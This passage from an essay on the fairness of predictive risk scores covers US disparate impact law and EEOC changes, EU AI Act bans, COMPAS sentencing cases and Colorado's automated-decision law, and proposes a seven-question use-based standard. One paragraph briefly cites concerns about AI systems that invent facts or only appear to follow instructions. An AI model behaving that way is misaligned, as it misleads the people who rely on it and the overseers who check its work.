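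If no such alternative exists, the employer wins, whatever caused the difference in scores. The firm that wanted a trainee electrician could lawfully choose Carla over Aliyah if its maths test was related to the job and nobody could suggest a better one. Disparate impact law protects people like Aliyah from unnecessary barriers, but does not require an employer to accept a weaker candidate to avoid compounding an injustice. Eidelson would also find the law too lenient in some cases, because a test necessary for the business can still sustain a racial pattern.

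### Less federal enforcement

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In the order, he argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race so that their numbers look balanced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September.

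The order's concern has some historical basis, as Gottfredson's account of race-norming showed. But adjusting scores by race is now illegal, and an employer can respond to a disparity by looking for a better test instead.

In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending the workforce reports it has required since 1966. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, explains that companies with at least 100 employees must count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. The agency called the reports unnecessary for enforcement and burdensome, and its chair, Andrea Lucas, said they may encourage employers to discriminate. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the agency has used the data to set priorities and to inform some investigations. The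 reports cannot prove that a test has a disparate impact, because they do not cover the applicants an employer rejected, but investigators can use them to decide which employers to look at first.

In October the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had advised employers that an arrest does not prove someone committed a crime. For convictions, it told them to consider the offence, how long ago it was and the job. The agency has sent the White House a further proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The 1978 guidelines with the four-fifths rule fit that description.

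The three stages are still law, because neither a president nor an agency can repeal a statute. Workers can still sue their employers, but a rejected applicant seldom knows how many other people failed the same test, and will find it hard to prove a disparity without an agency that can demand the figures. An employer with an unvalidated test therefore runs less risk than before.

### Purposes the EU forbids

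The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, and two of these bans concern predictions about people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

The ban on *social scoring* covers systems that evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as governments.

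The ban on using data from an unrelated context against people applies even when the prediction is accurate. Suppose a landlord finds that people with many library fines pay their rent late, and rejects applicants on that basis. The prediction might be correct, but the fines come from an unrelated context. By contrast, a bank can generally use missed loan payments to decide on a new loan. The ban would probably not help Sandy, because her savings account and car payment are financial facts that a landlord could call relevant to her rent. The ban also does not cover a score used only to help people, so the same score can be legal for one use and illegal for another.

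The second ban covers systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling here means evaluating someone by automated processing of their personal data. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The preamble cites the presumption of innocence and states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt or type of car alone.

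The Act's ban is close to Sabera's view that the state should not treat people as criminals because of a forecast, but the word "solely" makes it much weaker than hers. The Act allows tools that predict offending partly from other information, but lists them as high-risk and sets conditions on their use. Where COMPAS would fall is debatable. Its scores draw on past arrests, which a vendor could call objective facts about crime. A defendant could answer that those facts concern old offences and are not evidence about one he has not committed. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not stop a city from using one to send patrols to a formerly redlined neighbourhood.

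The high-risk category also includes many tools for hiring, education, credit, life and health insurance, and public benefits. Their providers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, document the tools' accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses just listed, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices.

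Until then, lenders have to follow the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied predictions and that banks made the decisions, a distinction similar to the one Scantamburlo and colleagues draw. The court held that dividing the work between two companies did not exempt the agency from the law.

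### How much weight a score may have

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The scores also may not be the determining factor in a sentence, and judges must receive a written warning about their limits, including that they describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.

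Under this rule, a judge could not openly double Paul Zilly's sentence because of his COMPAS forecast. But a judge who had seen the forecast could give the same sentence and cite the seriousness of the offence, and it would be hard to prove that the forecast was the reason. Kentucky's experience suggests that official recommendations can influence judges even when they add little information.

Eric Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex, and the court replied that this made the predictions more accurate. A similar defence had failed in *Manhart*, although nobody doubted that the tables were accurate. The outcomes differed because *Manhart* was decided under Title VII, which covers employers, while Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process. American law therefore forbids an employer to use sex to set a pension contribution, but allows a Wisconsin judge to consider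 a risk score that depends on it.

Colorado has moved from rules about discrimination towards rules about procedure. In 2024 it passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but the law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, omits the duty of reasonable care, mandatory impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still named the repealed ban as an example of what the administration opposes.

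The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Bail and sentencing are not on the list. An organisation must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language how the tool contributed to it. The person can then ask to correct false data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the tool, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

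Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. Victims of discrimination can still sue under older laws, and neither using an algorithm nor complying with the new Act is a defense.

The Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date in late November. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before that date. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least another twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

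The right to correct data helps people whose records are wrong. If a Colorado lender rejects Darnell because a database understates his salary, he can have the salary corrected and ask for a new decision. But if his recorded salary is accurate, and low because employers discriminated against him, the Act does not require the lender to change the record or a score based on it. He can ask for a human review, but the Act does not specify whether the reviewer should treat past discrimination as a reason to approve the loan.

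## How could a use-based standard work alongside the fairness criteria?

A human reviewer in Colorado who reconsiders Darnell's loan still has to decide which facts should count. A *use-based standard* could help, because it applies to a particular use of a score and not just to the score itself. The standard below combines ideas from writers who disagree with one another, and none of them has proposed it in this form.

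Anyone who wants to use a score first writes down what will happen to people because of it, such as "jailed until trial" or "offered a place on a job programme", and then answers seven questions in order.

1. Is the tool valid for the right target?
2. What do the group criteria reveal?
3. Does the evidence depend on injustice?
4. Is the action punitive or supportive in practice?
5. Does the action deepen disadvantage?
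6. Is there a less harmful alternative?
7. Can the person contest it?

### What each question adds

The right prediction target depends on the use. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe a tool they built for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which handles misdemeanour cases. A unit there wanted to prepare individual plans, such as treatment in place of an ordinary sentence, for people who keep returning to court. The tool predicts who will have a new case or jail booking within six months. New cases and bookings are a poor measure of crime, but they are what the unit needs to predict, because a plan takes effect only if the person comes back. A court that jails people to prevent crime could not defend the same target in this way.

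**Group criteria** show how a tool's errors are distributed across groups. Without them, a court could answer the other six questions well and still not notice that its tool misses far more people in one group than in another.

**Dependence on injustice.** Two tools can make identical errors while drawing on very different evidence. The Counterfactual Independence Principle distinguishes them by whether their evidence would still predict the outcome in a just society.

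Whether a prediction is used to punish people or to support them determines which errors matter most. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing predictive models, recommends comparing false positives across groups when an action is punitive and false negatives when it is assistive, on the grounds that unneeded help hurts nobody. But unneeded help can harm people, and *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) points out that the harm depends on how welcome and how restrictive the help is. McConvey and colleagues imagine a student, the first in her family to attend college, whom a warning system flags largely because of her postcode and funding. She is coping well, and takes the adviser's call as a sign that the college thinks she doesn't belong.

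**Disadvantage.** Error rates don't measure the harm to people whom a tool flags correctly. A man who would have been arrested again still loses his job when a court jails him, and his children lose his wages. If these losses fall mostly on a group that is already badly off, Hellman and Eidelson would each see a reason against the policy, even if every prediction were correct.

**Alternatives.** The questions so far are about the proposed use alone. A court also has to compare that use with alternatives such as releasing everyone, sending reminders, or having a judge decide without a score.

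People need to be able to contest decisions, because a policy that is good on the whole can still be wrong for one person. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that showing people why an algorithm's decision is correct helps them more than showing them how the algorithm works. A defendant may receive the full list of weights in a risk tool, but to dispute his detention he needs to know why a total of 8 should keep him in jail.

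If a tool fails on its target, nobody should use it for that purpose, however good the other answers are. How the other answers count depends on the use. A punitive use also needs good answers about whether there are alternatives and whether people can contest it. The case for a punitive use must be stronger if the evidence depends on injustice or the action deepens disadvantage. For a supportive use, dependence on injustice counts in favour of using the tool, and the main danger is leaving people out. These questions do not settle whether the state may ever jail people for predicted crimes.

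### The two groups, with a jail and with a job programme

The invented tool from earlier is calibrated and flags everyone with an 80% chance of a new arrest within two years.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 100 | 160 |

Suppose a court jails all 700 flagged people until trial. Of these, 560 would have been arrested again within two years. But the court mainly wants to prevent violence before trial. If one in ten of those new arrests is for violence, only 56 of the 700 would have been arrested for violence, and some of those arrests would have come after the trial. The court could reasonably decide, on these numbers alone, not to jail everyone who was flagged.

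If the court still chooses any new arrest as the target, it will wrongly hold 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. Suppose an auditor traces part of the difference between the groups to heavier policing where group A lives. The evidence then depends partly on injustice, so the court should be more cautious. The policy would impose the burden of jail on half of group A and a fifth of group B. If group A is already poorer, the lost jobs and homes will make it poorer still. The court would also have to explain why reminders, transport or supervision would not be enough. A defendant can correct a mistake in his criminal record, but he cannot show that he is one of the 140 people held needlessly, because jail denies him the chance to avoid arrest while free. On these facts, the court should not use the tool's flag as a reason to jail people. Jail might be easier to justify with a tool that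 identified a few people very likely to commit serious violence soon.

Now suppose the court uses the same scores to offer every flagged person a voluntary place on an effective programme that helps people find work and housing. The 140 flagged people who would have had no new arrest get help they may not have needed. The more serious error is missing people who go on to have a new arrest. The court misses 100 of these people in group A (20%) and 160 in group B (50%), so group B now has the stronger complaint.

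The remedy for unequal error rates also changes with the use. To miss only 20% of the people in group B who will be arrested, the court would have to reach 96 more of them. Those it now misses all have scores of 0.2, so it would need to offer places to about 480 more people. A city might well pay for those places if each one is cheap, though nobody would jail 480 more people to make error rates equal.

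Equalizing false positive rates would make no sense here, because to bring group A's rate down to group B's, the court would have to withdraw help from about 353 of the 500 flagged people in A, including 282 who will have a new arrest. Long objects to the criterion partly for this reason. In *Fairness in machine learning* he warns that when a decision confers a benefit, equal false positive rates can require a higher threshold for black defendants, so fewer of them get help. He thinks the criterion will also be "a distraction, not a guide" for pretrial detention. That seems too strong, because when the tool is used for detention, the 100 and the 40 are people in jail. A court can instead follow Fleisher and treat the difference as a reason to investigate.

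The remaining answers mostly favour the programme. If heavy policing has raised group A's scores, that is another reason to offer its members help, though fewer police stops might help some of them more than a job course. If group B is the poorer group, the tool could widen the gap between the groups by missing half the people in B who will be arrested. The court could reduce that risk by letting anyone apply, or by offering places to whole districts without using scores. Open applications would also help the people the tool missed more than a right of appeal would, because they have no decision to appeal against.

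### A supportive use with 150 places

The Los Angeles project had to choose among such options with far fewer places. At the start of 2017, the records covered 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, and 18,374 of them (4.4%) returned within six months. The unit could prepare plans for about 150 people. Of the 150 people the tool ranked highest, 109 returned.

Rodolfa and colleagues saw little harm in false positives, because a plan for someone who never returns goes unused. They could do little to reduce the total number of false negatives, since even a perfect list of 150 people would have missed more than 99% of those who returned. They therefore compared the share of returning people in each group who were on the list. It was 0.81% for black people and 0.66% for white people, and Hispanic people were considerably underrepresented.

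Rodolfa and colleagues found two ways to make the shares equal across groups. If the unit kept to 150 places and used a different cutoff for each group, 70.7% of the people on the list would return instead of 72.7%, a difference of three people. If it expanded the list to 218, it would not have to remove anyone. They also offered the office a version that reached a larger share of the groups whose members return most often, to try to narrow the existing gap. They treated the choice as a policy matter and left it to the office. All of these options assume that the plans help people, which they say the office should test regularly.

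### A line between detention and services

The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025), a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney, proposes a simpler rule for American criminal justice. It calls for a moratorium on any use of AI that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. In pretrial work, this would rule out using AI to decide whom to detain or release. Case managers could still use it to summarise files, identify clients who need help urgently, and suggest services or housing, as long as people oversee the sensitive decisions. Agencies would first have to test even these tools, at a minimum on representative data.

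This is a use-based rule, since it allows a prediction for one purpose and forbids it for another. It is much easier to apply than seven questions, because an administrator does not need a theory of injustice to tell a detention hearing from a housing referral. But it does not address whether the help reaches different groups equally, or why some clients look more urgent than others.

It can also be hard to tell whether a tool affects liberty. If a judge makes attendance at a service a condition of release, a missed appointment can send someone back to jail, so a tool that suggests services may affect liberty. Adler and colleagues themselves suggest a courtroom tool to estimate the risk that incarceration would pose to a particular person. That tool would also affect liberty, and the moratorium as worded seems to forbid it. The seven questions could allow it if courts used it only as a reason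 to keep people out of jail.

Adler and colleagues base their argument mainly on the unreliability of AI, including systems that invent facts or only appear to follow instructions. Those worries don't apply to the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points from a table, and the brief refers to pretrial risk tools as an earlier technology. A court could perhaps ban AI from its bail hearings and still detain people because of their points. It makes little difference to a defendant whether the score came from a neural network or a points table.

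### Who decides what is unjust?

Two of the seven questions require a view about injustice, and people disagree about it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) bases an objection on this disagreement. When people call an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a protest, they make a moral demand that someone fix the algorithm, compensate its victims or restrict its use. The paper argues that we may impose such a demand on others only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, since otherwise we are just pushing them around. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides reason without mistakes, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality.

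Even so, the paper argues that people can reasonably disagree about whether inequality is unjust in itself and whether it is wrong to contribute to an injustice. Taylor Swift's ticket sales may widen inequalities that favour white and conventionally attractive performers, but it hardly follows that it is wrong for her to sell tickets.

The main example is screening for an eye disease caused by diabetes, where trained staff detect 90% of the serious cases among people who attend. An algorithm detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Everyone is better off, but the groups are less equal, so a strict egalitarian would object, though many others would not. The paper concludes that we should not call this algorithm biased. If it detected only 89% of cases in the first group, doctors who relied on it would give those patients less than the accepted standard of care, which would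 be wrong on any reasonable view. An algorithm counts as biased only if it is less accurate for a group, its use is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable standard, and its users are beyond reasonable dispute shirking their responsibilities.

This argument is strongest against a regulator who tells a private lender how to treat Darnell, because the regulator would be imposing a view that some careful people reject, that lenders have a duty not to compound other people's discrimination. But the paper allows a company to hold its own algorithm to a stricter standard, so the lender can still choose to ask about injustice. A law could also require good answers to the questions about targets, alternatives and appeals, because those questions depend less on a theory of distributive justice.

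The argument works quite differently for detention because the court itself is using power. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems in a society's basic institutions must themselves meet a standard of public justification. If we may not call a bank's tool biased while reasonable people disagree, it would be odd to let the state jail someone while reasonable people disagree about whether a forecast justifies it. Libertarians are among the most permissive theorists in the paper's discussion of lending, but they allow coercion only when necessary to protect people from wrongful force or fraud, so they would be among the hardest to persuade that a 0.8 chance of some new arrest is enough to justify detention.

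One could also reject the requirement itself, since democracies often pass laws on moral questions that thoughtful people dispute. A court or agency that asks about injustice should at least say which policies it counts as unjust, so that people who disagree can see the basis for its conclusion.

### If the court refuses the tool, who decides?

When a court gives up a tool, a judge still decides, and the New York bail simulation suggests that the judge may predict less accurately. Suppose judges without the tool would also jail 700 people from the two groups, but 250 of them would have had no new arrest, compared with 140 with the tool. Refusing the tool would then jail 110 more people needlessly. The Center for Justice Innovation's own earlier study of more than 175,000 New York City defendants concluded that a more targeted use of risk assessments could both significantly reduce detention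 and ease racial disparities, benefits that a ban could forfeit.

The objection is valid against any standard that examines only algorithms. The question about alternatives partly answers it, because a judge deciding without the tool is one alternative, and the same questions apply to that judge's decisions. A judge who detains people on instinct may not have a clear outcome in mind, may rely on evidence shaped by the same injustice, and may be harder to challenge than a printed score.

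The tool's advantage over the judge still would not justify jailing 700 people if jailing far fewer would be better. The court could treat a low score as a reason for release without treating a high score as a reason for jail. That would help the 1,300 people with scores of 0.2, and the other 700 would get hearings about specific threats or plans to flee. Judges might come to read the lack of a low score as a warning, so the court would need to check whether they had begun to detain more of those 700 people than before.

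### Help that turns into something else

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot programme with a list of 426 people whom an algorithm rated at highest risk of gun violence. Morris (2016) reports that social workers were originally meant to reach them before they became involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and her colleagues think some officers may have used the list to find suspects.

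In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used grades, child welfare records and other data to list more than 400 schoolchildren who might "fall into a life of crime". The office told the Tampa Bay Times that school officers used the list only to offer support and "mentorship". The same office also ran a prediction programme under which deputies went to people's homes even without evidence of a crime. In December 2024 the sheriff admitted that this programme had led to repeated violations of the Constitution, according to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement by the Institute for Justice, which had sued over the programme. The admission does not show that anyone misused the school list, but it gives parents a reason to ask who will be doing the mentoring.

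The fourth question includes the words "in practice" because of cases like these. An assessor should find out whether people can refuse the help without a penalty, how many receive it, and whether the police can see the list.

Even if a programme passes these checks, others may want to use its scores for a different purpose. Collins (2018), in *Punishing Risk*, shows that this has happened with risk tools in sentencing. Their developers intended them to help prison and parole authorities make decisions after sentencing, such as which rehabilitation programmes to choose, and warned against using them to set the penalty. By 2018, courts in more than twenty jurisdictions were consulting them at sentencing anyway. Collins calls this "off-label" use, like prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators have not approved it for. A broad measure of risk may be good enough for choosing a training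 course, but when a judge uses it at sentencing, someone can go to prison partly because of his sex or schooling.

Legal limits on reuse help, but officials do not always observe them. Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, collects data to pay for their care. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, July 2026) reports on court filings showing that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, which had passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company. A judge had limited the use of such data in immigration enforcement, and he later ordered 22 states and the federal government to agree on the order's scope (Law360, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

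This danger is a reason for an agency to assess the worst likely use of a score as well as the intended one. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could do harm if the wrong agency used it, and say that they worked closely with the organisations involved to prevent this. But the list of 150 people belongs to an office that also prosecutes, and a future city attorney might treat it as a list of people to punish more severely. The office could reduce this risk by deleting each list after six months, when the predictions expire, and barring its prosecutors from using the scores to argue for harsher sentences. If an agency can't prevent punitive reuse, it should judge the tool as though the use were punitive, or help people without scoring them.

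### Can anyone audit it?

An auditor can calculate a false positive rate but has no formula for identifying "a less harmful alternative". A company could answer all seven questions reassuringly without changing its practices.

However, single numbers are less decisive than they look. In one demonstration of *Aequitas*, with a fairness threshold of 0.8, the model failed on every measure for at least some groups. The auditors had to know whether the action was assistive or punitive before they could tell which failures mattered. Numbers can also give false reassurance, as in the fairness theatre that McConvey and colleagues describe.

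An agency can make its answers easier to check by deciding, before the programme starts, which figures it will track for each question and which results would make it end the programme. For the job programme, it could publish how many people in each group it missed, how many flagged people received a place, and how many times the police asked for the list. Auditors could use these figures to check whether the programme is what its managers say it is, though they might still disagree about how much inequality is too much. Chicago could have decided in advance to end its pilot if people on the list were arrested more often and shot no less often, which is what Saunders and her colleagues found.
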